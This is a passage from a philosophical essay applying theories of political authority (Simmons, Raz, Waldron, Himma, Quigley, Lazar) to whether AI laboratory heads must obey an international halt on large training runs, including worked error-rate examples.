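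Most people object even to what Taylor, in *Territorial Jurisdiction*, calls ideal takeovers, in which the new rulers use no violence, respect everyone's rights and govern justly. The example therefore does not seem to depend on the fact that real annexations are violent and usually unjust. A treaty organisation that sent inspectors into a country outside the treaty would be taking over a small part of that country's government, even if it treated everyone there fairly. If Simmons is right, its fairness would not oblige the engineers there to obey it.

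A state's agreement to a treaty does not mean that each person who lives there has agreed to it. Simmons argues that an illegitimate state cannot have a legitimate government, because it lacks the rights it would have to entrust to one. By the same reasoning, if the laboratory head's government has no right to her obedience, it cannot pass one to the organisation's Executive Council by signing a treaty.

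### When only one scheme will do

Functionalists base a state's authority on the vital work it does, and they deny that people always have a choice about whom to support. Jeremy Waldron, a functionalist, holds that people have a natural duty to support the laws of a just state. *The Scope of Our Natural Duties* (Tunick 1998) quotes his view that the law's demand for compliance does not depend on "any contingency such as consent or receipt of benefits".

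Functionalists can answer the Amnesty example by pointing out that a state not only promotes existing justice but also chooses among the many sets of rules about property or contracts that would be fair. Sending money to a court abroad does not settle where a man's land ends and his neighbour's begins, so to treat his neighbour justly he must follow the rules in force between them. Teaching notes on Waldron from Pomona College explain that insiders, to whom a state's rules apply, must comply with them, while outsiders need only refrain from undermining the state's work.

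A common limit on training runs resembles a property rule in that a somewhat higher or lower number might work equally well, but laboratories that follow different numbers cannot reassure one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia, citing Waldron and George Klosko, gives the general argument three requirements: the end must be urgent enough to create a duty, it must be achievable only through a coordinated effort, and a central institution must be the only or the best way to coordinate.

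A halt meets these requirements if the danger is real and large, which is a considerable assumption. Nobody disputes that preventing extinction is urgent. Coordination also seems necessary, since a laboratory or country that stopped alone might only hand the lead to the next one. The case is weakest on the need for a central institution, because several governments could adopt the same limit and inspect one another without any single body being indispensable. The laboratory head would still have to keep to the common limit, but she would have no special duty to obey whichever official announced it. While several proposals are still competing, she can also reasonably ask why she should follow one rather than another.

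Simmons's usual answer to functionalists works poorly here. He says that states can survive without everyone's participation, so a few people may opt out. That is true of a country with millions of taxpayers, but there are few laboratories at the frontier, and one that carried on might cancel the benefit of the others' restraint. Simmons says that a person may decline to join an arrangement essential to other people's well-being, provided that her participation is not necessary to its success. He also accepts that someone has a duty to obey a state if accepting membership is her only way to fulfil another duty. If a laboratory can avoid helping to cause a catastrophe only by accepting the common limit, Simmons's own theory appears to require acceptance without consent.

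Elsewhere in the same article, Simmons writes that if an institution would collapse merely because unwilling people stayed out of it, that is itself an argument that it has no right to force them in. This fits badly with his concession, at least where other people's lives depend on the institution. The best way to reconcile the two may be to ask whether the person is only staying out. Someone who ignores a neighbourhood association does nothing to its members, whereas a laboratory that trains a dangerous model while others hold back adds to the danger the others are trying to prevent. Simmons never counts that as mere non-participation.

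He has other replies. The duty he concedes is narrow and would not oblige the laboratory head to obey the halting body in general. He insists that whether obedience is the best way to protect other people is an empirical question, which nobody may answer by assumption. He also holds that others can claim only her *fair share* of effort, which might be less than the body demands. These replies leave her free to ignore badly designed rules, but they give her little help if the danger is real and the rules are necessary.

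The concession brings Simmons closer to Raz than his business comparison would suggest, since both make obedience depend on how well it serves reasons that a person already has. But Simmons requires that obedience be the only way to fulfil a duty, whereas Raz normally requires only that the person follow her reasons better by obeying. If the halting body merely judged risks somewhat more accurately than the laboratory head, Raz could say that it had authority over her, and Simmons would deny it.

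The concession also depends on how much each person's cooperation matters. Christopher Wellman, another functionalist, points out that one citizen's disobedience usually makes no discernible difference to what a state can do. Likewise, the draft treaty would require somebody who owns 20 of Nvidia's H100 processors to report them, but the halt would survive if she did not. Wellman therefore turns to fairness. He argues that people who benefit from a joint effort to prevent disaster must do their part by following its rules.

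The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick objected to a principle of this kind. In his example, neighbours take turns entertaining one another over a public loudspeaker, and a person who happens to hear them does not owe them a day of her time. Klosko replies that some benefits, unlike music, are indispensable to a satisfactory life, so people can owe something in return for them without having accepted them. Survival is surely one of these benefits. A critic can still say that the owner of the 20 processors takes no unfair advantage of anyone if she puts equal effort into another urgent cause. A laboratory that kept training while its rivals stopped would have a much weaker defence, because it would gain both the safety their halt provides and a competitive advantage over them.

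The functionalist answers the boundary argument in a similar way. In her review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stilz draws on Kant to defend the view that a state may rule unwilling people only when other people's rightful freedom depends on it. Americans do not need to govern Mexicans to be free themselves, so annexing Mexico is wrong. But a state may rule an anarchist who regularly deals with his neighbours, because their rights need common institutions to define and enforce them. Engineers abroad who are building something that could kill everyone resemble the anarchist more than the annexed Mexicans.

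This reply gives a halting body control only over what threatens other people. Taylor reaches a similar limit by arguing that the more serious the wrongs a state commits or threatens, the more interference it is open to. A country that sheltered a forbidden project might lose its right against sanctions, or against an attack on the project, but keep its right to run its own schools and courts. But these are rights of states against interference, so losing them would not by itself give anyone in the country a duty to obey. Simmons, too, allows that a body with no right to be obeyed may sometimes use force in a crisis.

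Stilz also thinks that consent theory treats very different people alike. In Simmons's view, a colonial subject and an ordinary citizen who never consented are both coerced illegitimately, but Stilz thinks the British Empire's Indian subjects had a stronger complaint than a Liverpool resident who had not consented. Similarly, an engineer whose country rejected the halt treaty seems to have a stronger objection than an American laboratory head whose elected legislature approved it. Simmons can partly allow for this, since he says that illegitimate states differ in how widely and severely they violate rights, but his demand for individual consent does not explain the difference.

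### Whether the right people hold the power

The philosopher Seth Lazar does not require each person's consent, but he too denies that good results are enough. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), he writes about people and companies that use AI to exercise power over others, for instance by deciding what they see online. He argues that such power always raises objections based on individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination, even when it is used for noble ends. Good results might override these objections, but to answer them fully, the right people must use the power in the right way and for the right ends.

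Lazar's clearest example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Contact-tracing apps needed to work with a Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple had developed. The companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not support human contact tracers. Lazar sets aside whether they struck the right balance. He objects that two companies made a decision for everyone that belonged to the public health authorities of liberal democracies.

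Lazar writes about power that people exercise through AI, but his standards also bear on power over its development. He thinks exercising power in the right way means that those in charge should treat like cases alike, explain their decisions, allow people to contest them and face removal for persistent misconduct. The draft treaty falls short of these standards for laboratories, because only states could bring a formal complaint. Lazar also holds that the more an institution pervades people's lives, the more important it is that authority over it come from the people it serves. A halt would serve everyone whom AI might kill, so a council led by two powerful states would owe them an explanation of who had authorised it.

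By this standard, the laboratory head can object to a halt imposed by a body that lacks authority. But if the people at risk could authorise a body through fair institutions, her personal refusal would not defeat its authority. The standard also counts against her. If Google and Apple had no authority to settle the balance between privacy and public health, it is hard to see what entitles an AI company to decide how much danger everyone else should face.

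### Consent theorists on the four orders

A consent theorist assessing an order to stop a training run would ask what the run does to other people. If it is dangerous, the laboratory head must stop it, with or without an order. If it is harmless but would wreck a halt on which lives depend, she also has a duty to stop, under Simmons's concession. Otherwise she may continue, unless she has agreed not to. For example, a laboratory that accepted the limit in return for government computing time would have to keep to it even if its run were safe.

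The hard case is a training run that will probably be harmless but might be catastrophic. Simmons says the basic duty is not to harm others *directly*, and he does not explain in his article how large a risk counts as harm. A consent theorist should hesitate to give the developer the benefit of the doubt, since the strangers she puts at risk have not consented either.

The order to admit inspectors is harder to justify. Simmons holds that a state may demand of unwilling inhabitants only what one person could demand of another if there were no state. A neighbour with good evidence that a data centre's owner was building something deadly could perhaps insist on looking inside, but he could hardly insist on a full register of her equipment every 90 days. She would owe regular reports only if she had agreed to them, or if the halt could not work without hers. The halt might well depend on reports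 from a leading laboratory, but it would not depend on reports from the owner of 20 processors, who could refuse without wronging anyone.

A chip supplier is normally free to turn customers away, so he may follow the halting body's list if he likes. He *must* refuse a buyer only if the sale would help to cause serious harm or if he has agreed to the restrictions. But if he has already promised chips to a developer, an order from a body with no authority over him does not cancel the promise. The danger of the sale might cancel it, much as a person may miss a lunch appointment to help a sick friend. Without evidence that the buyer is dangerous, the consent theorist would expect the supplier to deliver.

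Consent matters most when the laboratory head is expected to keep complying with a limit she has come to think mistaken. If she freely accepted the limit and a procedure for changing it, she must normally follow that procedure and keep to the limit in the meantime, even if she is right. The consent theorist sees this as keeping her word, though Wolff would see it as surrendering her judgement. If she never accepted the limit, the order gives her no new duty. She may then exceed the limit as soon as she can do so without endangering anyone or undermining a halt that protects people.

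## Raz's answers to Wolff and to consent theorists

Wolff assumed that a responsible person decides each action on its merits. Raz thought that such a person could also decide, on good grounds, to let somebody else's judgement settle a whole class of actions. On his view, a laboratory head who obeys a body that orders a halt is still reasoning, because she has concluded that she will make fewer mistakes about training runs by following its orders than by following her own judgement.

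### Deciding to defer

The laboratory head can work out whose judgement about runs is more reliable without first settling whether a particular run should go ahead. She can compare her past decisions with the halting body's, ask what evidence it has that she lacks, and notice that the people who wrote her safety report will earn a bonus if the run goes ahead. The same reasoning sometimes favours her own judgement. *Against Deference to Authority* (Quigley 2023) recalls Raz's example of a pharmacologist who knows so much about drugs that she should decide for herself whether to take an illegal one for a rare condition. On other subjects, the pharmacologist would still do better to follow the law.

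One version of this reply, which Gur (2024) attributes to Raz in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, accepts Wolff's duty of autonomy and argues that authority is compatible with it. An autonomous person acts on her own assessment of all her reasons, and these can include reasons to let someone else decide certain matters. If the laboratory head has such reasons and ignores them out of pride, she falls short of Wolff's own standard. She also doesn't have to follow orders blindly, as Wolff feared she would, because she can check the body's record from time to time without checking every order.

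A defender of Raz can also deny that anyone has a duty to make every final decision herself. The strangers whom a training run might kill have an interest in surviving it, but no obvious interest in whether the laboratory head reached the decision on her own. Raz's independence condition fits this view, since it treats deciding for oneself as very important in some parts of life and less important in others. This reply is safer for defenders of a halt because it works even if obedience reduces the developer's autonomy, though it won't persuade anyone who shares Wolff's Kantian starting point.

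Gur doubts that the more conciliatory version removes the conflict. He argues that even if Raz's account meets Wolff's challenge, one aspect of a person's autonomy has to give way to another. The laboratory head uses her judgement to choose whom to follow, but gives up acting on it in the particular case. Under a halt that lasts for decades, she might make that choice once and live with the sacrifice for the rest of her career, unless she keeps reviewing the body's performance. Gur also cites Stanley Milgram, the psychologist known for experiments on obedience, who thought that people who submit to authority tend to lose their sense of responsibility. That danger seems greatest among the people who would enforce a halt, such as an officer who defers to an order to destroy a foreign data centre.

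### Why an order has to replace her own reasons

The laboratory head might accept all this and still want to treat the order as one weighty consideration among several. Raz thought governments ask for more. In a passage quoted in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right to* (Himma 2007), Raz imagines a government that asks its subjects only to give its laws "some weight in [their] considerations". He says governments do not speak like this. They claim to be better judges of how people should act and expect compliance from those who disagree. His argument that a legitimate authority may expect this depends on error rates.

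Suppose the laboratory head makes 100 decisions about whether to stop or continue a run and gets 70 right, while the halting body gets 90 right. These figures are made up, and Placani would doubt that the head could know the real ones. If their errors are independent, both are right 63 times (0.7 × 0.9 × 100) and both are wrong three times (0.3 × 0.1 × 100). They disagree on the other 34 decisions, of which the body gets 27 right (0.3 × 0.9 × 100) and the head gets seven right (0.7 × 0.1 × 100). The head gets 90 right if she always follows the body, but only her original 70 if she overrides it whenever they disagree.

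As a compromise, a person could give the order extra weight and override it less often. Raz considered treating an authority's reasons as 20 percent stronger than they seem. He objected, in a passage Quigley quotes, that this helps only where it leads a person to agree with the authority. Where she still disagrees, she is as unreliable as before. Suppose the extra weight reduces the laboratory head's overrides from 34 to ten, and she cannot tell her good overrides from her bad ones. About two of the ten will be right and eight wrong, so she will get about 84 decisions right. That is more than the 70 she gets right with 34 overrides, but she would do better by never overriding.

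If a researcher weighed the value of her research against the halt order, she would count that value twice, because the halting body already considered it when choosing the limit.

A laboratory's errors and a halting body's errors are unlikely to be independent in practice, because both may rely on the same tests and miss the same dangers. The result depends on how many of the 100 runs both judge wrongly.

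| Runs both judge wrongly | Runs on which they disagree | Halting body right | Laboratory head right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 (independent errors) | 34 | 27 | 7 |
| 8 | 24 | 22 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

If she overrides the body every time, she makes 20 fewer right decisions in every row. The more errors the two share, the less often they disagree, and the less likely she is to be right when they do. Shared errors therefore strengthen Raz's case against overriding, though they make agreement less reassuring. If their errors are independent, they are right in 63 of the 66 cases where they agree, or about 95 percent. If the body makes only mistakes that she also makes, they are right in 70 of 80, or 87.5 percent.

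An order restricts the laboratory head only when the body would stop a run that she would continue, and the example does not separate these cases from other disagreements. Suppose that ten of the 100 runs are dangerous, and that both judges are as accurate about dangerous runs as about harmless ones. With independent errors, the order restricts her in about nine of the 34 disagreements. The run is harmless in about six of those and dangerous in about three. She is therefore usually right when she thinks an order to stop is mistaken, even though the body is the better judge overall. Obeying still serves her reasons better if allowing a dangerous run is more than a little over twice as bad as needlessly stopping a harmless one. Few people would deny that when lives are at stake, but the argument now depends on how bad each kind of mistake is as well as on who makes more of them.

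### The charge of irrationality

People ordinarily settle conflicts between reasons by weighing them all and doing what has the most support, as Perry describes in *Second-Order Reasons*. According to Himma, the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd argues that a rational person always acts on the balance of the reasons available to her. On this view, it is never rational to let an order replace those reasons. If the laboratory head has evidence that her run is safe, an order seems to require her to act as though she lacked it.

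Raz's answer depends on what he called exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. Suppose someone has resolved not to answer angry messages after midnight because she knows her late-night replies usually turn out badly. If she thinks of an excellent reply at one in the morning, her resolution is a reason not to act on that thought. Raz set out the idea in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). According to Moore, in *Requiem for a Concept*, Raz later said that the book's only novel thesis was that such reasons are widely used. If exclusionary reasons exist, a person who respects them is responding to all her reasons, including those about which of the others to act on.

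Raz also limited what an order excludes. The laboratory head may go on thinking about it, collecting evidence against it and criticising it in public, so long as she does not act against it. She need not pretend to know less than she does. This seems enough to answer Hurd as long as the laboratory head has only the two records to go on, since deferring then gives better results by standards she already accepts.

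The objection is harder to answer when the laboratory head has learned something about the particular case. Quigley imagines an employee who may go home early when his work is done. The employee decides as a general policy not to consider leaving early, because thinking about it every day would be a nuisance. Over lunch one day he uses that afternoon as an example in conversation and realises that it would be an exceptionally good time to leave. If his policy excludes reasons, he must stay at his desk, although he has already done the thinking that the policy was meant to save him, and that does look absurd. But the laboratory head's policy exists because she makes mistakes, and she may also have felt sure of her judgment on many of the 30 runs she misjudged.

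Quigley replies that people sometimes have information that separates their good judgements from their bad ones, and that Raz's argument about error rates assumes they don't. The example supports him slightly. Suppose the laboratory head knows 20 of the 100 runs very well and gets 19 of them right. She gets 51 of the other 80 right, so her total is still 70, and the body remains 90 percent reliable on every type of run. She and the body will disagree on about three of the familiar runs, and she will be right on about two of those. If she overrides the body only on the familiar runs, the number of correct decisions rises from 90 to about 91.

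Raz could say that the body has no authority over her on runs of that type, any more than the drug laws have over the pharmacologist. But useful information does not always apply to a whole type of case. In another of Quigley's examples, a government divides its territory into districts during a pandemic and bans travel between them. A woman's sick relative lives a few streets away, across a boundary, and cannot get proper care. She knows nothing special about epidemics and thinks the policy sensible, but she can see that the officials who drew the line did not consider her street. Quigley thinks she should cross. He argues that a law simple enough for everyone to follow will always produce such cases, and that nobody can list them in advance.

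A laboratory head whose run would exceed the limit by one percent is in a similar position, since she too knows that the exact number is somewhat arbitrary. But one visit hardly affects a pandemic, whereas other laboratories may be watching hers. She should also be wary of overconfidence. If she believes she is right about 95 percent of the familiar runs but is really right about 85 percent, overriding the body on them loses more than it gains. Raz and Quigley often recommend the same conduct. Quigley accepts that people are biased and suggests that they might disobey only when they are, say, more than 75 percent sure. Even if her 95 percent is accurate, the laboratory head has only a 68 percent chance of being right when the body disagrees with her, so by that standard she would obey.

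### Habits of obedience

Quigley would nevertheless replace exclusionary reasons with a habit of obedience. He defines a habit as an automatic disposition that a person can train and that unusual circumstances can interrupt. Commuters take the same route every day without considering other routes, but reconsider if they learn of construction on the way. Once something interrupts the habit, all the reasons count, including any for keeping the habit strong. He argues that a habit of obedience passes Raz's own test better than exclusionary reasons do, because it spares people constant deliberation without requiring them to obey orders they have good grounds to think mistaken. He does not mind whether the result counts as a weaker kind of authority or as scepticism about authority.

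Obeying out of habit is an attractive model for some of the orders in a halt. A company that reports its chips every 90 days will soon do it as routinely as it files its taxes, and its staff will stop and think only if a demand looks odd. But nobody shuts down a major training run out of habit. An order to do so would interrupt the laboratory head's habits, and she would then weigh everything, including the fortune she stands to lose. Quigley answers worries about bias by noting that a badly biased person would also misjudge where an authority's jurisdiction ends. That is true, but the laboratory head can assess the authority's general record in a quiet year, before she has a large sum at stake in a particular run. Raz's policy lets her rely on that earlier and calmer judgement.

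Quigley also expects habit, backed by the fear of punishment, to keep institutions stable in reasonably just societies. It probably does with millions of motorists, but a halt would depend on a few laboratories with large incentives to reconsider complying.

### Refusing consent for bad reasons

Raz argues against consent theorists by considering people who refuse an authority they have good reason to accept. Suppose four laboratory heads refuse to accept a well-designed halt. One has studied the evidence and honestly disagrees, one expects to make a fortune by continuing, one wants to spite a rival who supports the halt, and one has misread a decimal point in the risk report. According to consent theory, the halting body has no authority over any of them. Raz objects that this gives weight to irrational and immoral refusals. He sees no reason why greed or carelessness should release someone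 from a body's authority when she has compelling reasons to follow its orders.

Consent theorists can point out that people are often entitled to refuse for bad reasons. A woman may turn down a marriage proposal out of spite, and surgeons may not operate on a competent adult who refuses because of a horoscope. But these decisions concern a person's own life and body, where Raz too thought that deciding for oneself can be more important than deciding well. Training a model that might kill strangers is different, and consent theorists also forbid it, whatever the developer has agreed to, so fairly few cases remain in dispute. If a laboratory head refuses to halt out of spite, but her training run is harmless and only slightly above the limit, Raz could say that she must stop, whereas Simmons would say so only if the halt could not work without her.

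Raz also asked why consent should bind the people who give it. Himma quotes his complaint that consent theories "presuppose that consent is a valid source of obligations" without explaining why. Agreeing to commit a violent act, for example, does not oblige anyone to commit it. Raz held that consent to an authority binds only where something like the normal justification thesis is met. He doubted that a citizen's consent could by itself bind her to modern governments, given the enormous powers they claim. Suppose a laboratory agrees to follow the orders of a safety institute, and the institute then sets its limits to please its largest donor. On Raz's view, the agreement gives the institute no authority. Simmons might well agree, since he thinks that nobody can bind herself to an immoral arrangement. They would disagree about an honest institute whose judgement is no better than the laboratory's.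 Simmons would hold the laboratory to its word, while Raz would deny that the institute had authority, although the laboratory might still owe something to people who had relied on its agreement.

Consent then seems to add little to an authority's legitimacy, since it is not enough where Raz's conditions fail and unnecessary where they are met. Raz knew that many people find this view too thin, and in his 2006 article he took up the criticism that legitimate government requires a special bond between rulers and ruled. He considered whether consent or membership of a community might supply that bond. Earlier he had granted that people often properly accept an authority as a way of identifying with a group. But he called this a secondary justification, because accepting an authority in that way means trusting it to do its job properly, which presupposes some standard for doing the job.

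The consent theorist can fairly reply that the standard may explain why it was wise to trust someone, but not why anyone must obey him. People sensibly trust their plumbers without owing them obedience, and many foolish contracts are binding.

Himma, who rejects Raz's theory, also has doubts about consent. He argues that if an authority's legitimacy rests wholly on a person's consent, it lasts only as long as she consents, and she may withdraw her consent at any moment. The laboratory head could then leave the halt as soon as she thought the limit mistaken, which is when the halting body most needs her to comply. Consent theorists who model consent on promising can reply that people may not withdraw a promise at will once somebody has accepted it. Himma himself thinks that a promise binds because it has been accepted.

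### Being right and being in charge

Himma mainly disputes the idea that good judgement gives anyone a right to command. Himma imagines an adviser who is never wrong about morality and always tells people to do what it requires. The laboratory head ought to do whatever this adviser says, but she already had to do those things because they were right, so the adviser's orders add nothing. If an infallible adviser cannot create duties by giving orders, a halting body that is right 90 percent of the time surely cannot either.

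Raz usually replies that authorities do change people's reasons when they solve coordination problems, for instance by choosing which side of the road people must drive on. Himma agrees that driving on the wrong side is wrong, but says this is because it endangers people who expect drivers to keep to the rule. He adds that the source of the rule matters only because people tend to follow it. Wolff said much the same about the ship's captain.

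A better reply on Raz's behalf is that the laboratory head does not know which runs are dangerous. She had a duty not to endanger people before the order, but without the order she would often fail to fulfil it. Himma can say that she should therefore give the order great weight, as seriously ill patients do when they check their doctors' advice against the latest research and usually end up following it. He allows an order to replace her judgement entirely when she knows that the authority is infallible, when she knows that she is incompetent, or when the gap between them is so wide that second-guessing would be dangerous. He says that how often people can safely second-guess an authority is an empirical question. If the laboratory head got 88 decisions out of 100 right and the body got 90, they would disagree on about 20 runs and she would be right in about nine of them, so a little inside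 knowledge could easily make her judgement the better guide. If she got only 70 right, she would need much more. Raz and Himma therefore partly disagree about how wide such gaps usually are. But even a very wide gap would not convince Himma that the laboratory head wrongs the halting body by disobeying it, because he thinks a patient who ignores an excellent doctor does not wrong the doctor.

Himma also thinks Raz's test justifies too much. He describes two imaginary countries. The officials of Coercia enact exactly what reason requires, but they despise their subjects as an inferior race and never listen to them. Consentia's elected officials are no wiser than anybody else, but they consult the public and the voters can remove them. Raz's test makes Coercia legitimate but doesn't settle whether Consentia is. The test also seems to let an authority govern people's sex lives if it judges correctly,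 and to allow the death penalty for parking in front of a fire hydrant.

In *The Limits of Razian Authority*, Tucker (2012) answers part of this by arguing that Raz did set substantive limits on what authorities may decide, "albeit reluctantly and equivocally". He thinks a related objection from the legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz is more serious, namely that the normal justification thesis does not deny legitimacy to rational and expert dictators. According to Tucker, critics obscure the force of this objection by directing it at that thesis instead of at Raz's separate limits on jurisdiction. A council that judged every training run correctly but refused to hear from laboratories would be open to the same objection. Tucker's defence does not answer the example of the infallible adviser, because limits on which matters an authority may decide do not explain why being right about them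 should give it any power to command.

Wolff and Simmons deny that states have a right to obedience, but they don't claim that people could manage better without states. The political theorist Bruno Leipold describes a political anarchist who does claim this and uses Raz's own test to support it. If people would follow their reasons better through a stateless arrangement than by obeying the state, that arrangement has authority instead under Raz's theory. For example, the leading laboratories might form a pact with independent testers that judged dangerous runs better than an official council did. Governments could object that a voluntary pact has no way to stop a laboratory that leaves or never joins, which may well make it less effective. But if the pact did work better, a follower of Raz would have to say that a laboratory head must obey it and not the official, and that a rival who had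 never joined must obey it too.

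## What Raz's answers concede

If a voluntary pact of laboratories could have more authority than an official council, no government can take its authority for granted. Raz accepted this, along with several other limits on authority that anarchists and consent theorists can use against a halt. He set them out mainly in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), in the 2006 article and in a 2010 reply to the philosopher Stephen Darwall.

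### Authority that varies from person to person

Governments claim that their laws bind everyone in their territory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz thought that states also claim that their laws replace every other reason a citizen has for acting, except where the law makes an exception. He did not think they have that much authority. On his account, the same law can bind one citizen and not her neighbour. His example in *The Morality of Freedom* is a villager who has lived beside a river all his life, and so might not be under the government's authority on how to look after it.

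In the 2006 article, Raz concluded that political authorities probably have less authority than many, perhaps all, of them claim, and less than most people believe. He admitted that he then had to explain why so many people overestimate it. But he thought this easier than Wolff's task of explaining how people could be wrong to believe in legitimate authority at all.

This concession helps Simmons most. Both he and Raz denied that the residents of a reasonably just state have a general duty to obey it, and both assessed a state's authority over each person separately, though by different tests.

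A halt is a single rule for everybody, which is hard to reconcile with authority that varies from person to person. The need to stop together reduces the variation, because even a laboratory head who understands her own model better than any inspector cannot make her rivals stop. But the halting body solves that problem for her only if they do stop. Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, quote a passage from *The Morality of Freedom* in which Raz sees a strong case that no political authority can be legitimate unless people already recognise it and it already exercises power over them. His reason is that the case for political authority rests largely on solving coordination problems. A new treaty organisation that everyone ignored could not solve any, so its limits would not bind the laboratory head on this ground, however wisely it had chosen them. It would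 have to win compliance by persuasion or force before it could create a duty to comply.

Recognition might sometimes be enough for authority, even without power. Raz suggested in 2006 that the legitimate government of Poland in 1940 was arguably the one in exile in London, which most Poles recognised although it had no control over them. A halting body that most governments and laboratories recognised might have some authority before it could enforce a halt.

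People can also be under several authorities at once, as a child is under her parents, her school and the law. If their orders conflict, Raz said, the person has to decide as well as she can which is the more reliable guide. Suppose the treaty's Executive Council orders the laboratory head to stop, while her government, which has left the treaty, orders her to continue in the national interest. She has to judge for herself whom to follow, much as Wolff would want. Many developers could be in her position if the world were divided over a halt.

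It is also unclear whether a developer should judge the rules as a whole or part by part. Raz gave the regulation of medicines as an example of a service that most people need, and added that the rules might lack authority if they reflected the interests of drug companies and not of patients. He noted that he was setting aside the fact that the law governs much besides medicines. The draft treaty likewise combines several measures, including a limit on training runs, a register of chips and a ban on teaching certain research. If a developer has to judge the treaty as a whole, a sensible limit could lend authority to a foolish ban. It seems truer to Raz's approach to judge the parts separately wherever people can tell that one part serves them and another does not. The halting body could then have authority over a developer's training runs without having authority over what she teaches.

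She may still have moral reasons to obey a law that lacks authority over her. Raz thought there could be such reasons even in a country whose legal authorities are illegitimate, for instance to protect the country's stability. These reasons would be less useful than authority to a body imposing a halt, because she could weigh them against everything else.

### Decisions that belong to the person

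The independence condition goes furthest towards meeting Wolff's concern, since it can leave a decision to someone who will make it badly. Raz gave several reasons for it in 2006. People need practice in deciding because they will often have nobody else to rely on, so parents let their children make choices that the parents would make better. Some relationships also require a person's own choice, as marriage does where custom expects people to choose their own spouses. Finally, Raz thought that people are not fully themselves if agents, machines or superiors make too many of their decisions.

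Wolff could object that deciding for oneself always matters most, so the condition only restates the disagreement. Raz agreed that the condition does little to resolve it. His answer to Wolff relies on the normal justification thesis and on the claim that judgement is valuable chiefly because it helps people act on the reasons they have.

The laboratory head might say that building AI is her life's work, so whether to take its risks is hers to decide. Raz's example of medicines counts against her. He thought that drug safety rules do not infringe people's independence, since they do not make anybody take a drug, whereas a patient may well feel that she should decide for herself whether to undergo a treatment. The laboratory head is more like the drug's manufacturer, and the people whom a dangerous training run might kill are like patients who had no say in their treatment. Raz also thought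 that rescuers at the scene of an accident have a moral duty to accept somebody's direction if they can save lives only by doing so. Laboratories that can avoid a catastrophe only by stopping together would have the same duty.

Raz's grounds for independence do not fit her case well either. If she may not train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, she loses little practice in deciding and remains fully herself. The independence condition protects her better against the parts of a halt that concern what she may study, say or teach, because these choices shape a life much more. The draft treaty would bar people from teaching or publishing prohibited research, but a published method might also help somebody else build something deadly. Raz allowed that the reasons for deciding well and the reasons for deciding for oneself sometimes cannot be compared. Then there is no answer to whether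 the person is under the authority, a result he called uncomfortable. It would be more uncomfortable for a halting body, which would have to tell a researcher that she has a duty to keep silent when Raz's theory gives no answer.

Raz was writing about individuals, but a supporter of democracy might extend his condition to humanity as a whole and argue that people everywhere should decide together whether to build superintelligence, even if an expert council would decide better. The ground about being oneself extends most easily, since people might have a complaint even about a good decision if a few governments or the machines made it for the whole species. The ground about practice extends badly, because a child learns from mistakes she survives, and humanity might not survive a mistake about superintelligence.

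This extension would give the laboratory head no right to proceed. If she built superintelligence, she would be making the choice for everyone else, perhaps irreversibly. A halt leaves the choice open as long as people can lift it. The extended condition would count against a halt that one powerful state imposed with no procedure for ending it. It would be easier to reconcile with the Future of Life Institute's proposal, which would lift the ban only when there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and strong public support.

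The extension also has a serious weakness, because humanity can decide only through institutions, and their decisions will bind people who disagree. As Wolff pointed out about majority rule, a person who is outvoted has not decided for herself. The argument therefore does not protect anyone from having others decide. It is better understood as an argument about who should hold power over a shared danger, which was Lazar's question about Google and Apple.

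### Knowing that the conditions are met

In his 2006 article, Raz also required that people be able to know whether an authority is legitimate. If the laboratory head picked a halting body at random and it happened to be a good one, the head would have been lucky but would not know that the body was legitimate.

Raz held that how much people should inquire depends on how important the matter is and how much better they could expect to act by obeying. If a reasonable inquiry would not reveal that a body meets his conditions, it has no authority over them on that matter. On his view, someone who could not have found out that an order was legitimate has no duty to obey it, rather than a duty she may be excused for neglecting. He compared this with paying someone ten pounds to give you five. In ordinary circumstances you have no reason at all to do that, so it would be wrong to say that the cost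 outweighs your reason.

A halting body could therefore be right about every training run and still have no authority if nobody could tell that it was right. This helps anarchists who think legitimate states are possible but that none exist. They can deny the body's authority without showing that it judges badly, as long as they can show that developers cannot find out how well it judges.

A body's reliability is harder to check when the danger it guards against has no precedent. People can judge a medicines regulator by what happened to patients who took the drugs it approved. Nobody can compile a similar record for a body that exists to prevent extinction, because the absence of a catastrophe could mean either that the halt worked or that there was never any danger. The laboratory head could still check the body's predictions about what models will be able to do, examine its tests, and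 see whether her rivals have really stopped. The stakes are so high that Raz would expect her to investigate thoroughly before she gave up. But the draft treaty's restrictions on publishing could hide some of the evidence she needs. Officials who want a halt to bind developers in Raz's sense therefore have a reason to show them as much of the evidence as they safely can.

Star and Delmas think it is very hard to say how much a subject must know about a body's reliability to be under its authority. They worry that Raz's standard is too weak to make it plausible that anyone who meets it is under a practical authority. But if the standard is too strong, she will know so much about the body's reliability that she is simply believing an expert, and its order will work as advice.

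Star and Delmas do think the requirement explains why strangers lack authority. In their example, a stranger secretly collects accurate information about you, then gives you an instruction that could change your life. You have no duty to follow it, though you might if a coach you had hired gave you the same instruction based on the same information. Star and Delmas say that Raz can explain the difference without appealing to your contract with the coach, since you have good grounds to trust the coach but not the stranger. By the same reasoning, an intelligence agency that had secretly tested a laboratory's models could not bind the laboratory's head by ordering a shutdown without explanation, even if the agency's information was perfect.

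### Mistakes that need not bind

Raz held that even mistaken orders from a legitimate authority can bind people, because orders would be of little use if people had to check each one before obeying it. But he did not hold that every mistaken order binds.

An order replaces only the opposing reasons that the authority was supposed to consider, and only within its jurisdiction. Other reasons can still outweigh it. Suppose inspectors order the laboratory head to cut the power to a building, unaware that a hospital's records system runs on machines there. Their order does not replace her reason to keep the hospital running. Suppose instead they mistake a weather simulation for an AI training run and order her to stop it. In *The Morality of Freedom* Raz says that an authority's mistakes about the limits of its jurisdiction do not bind, so she may let the simulation finish.

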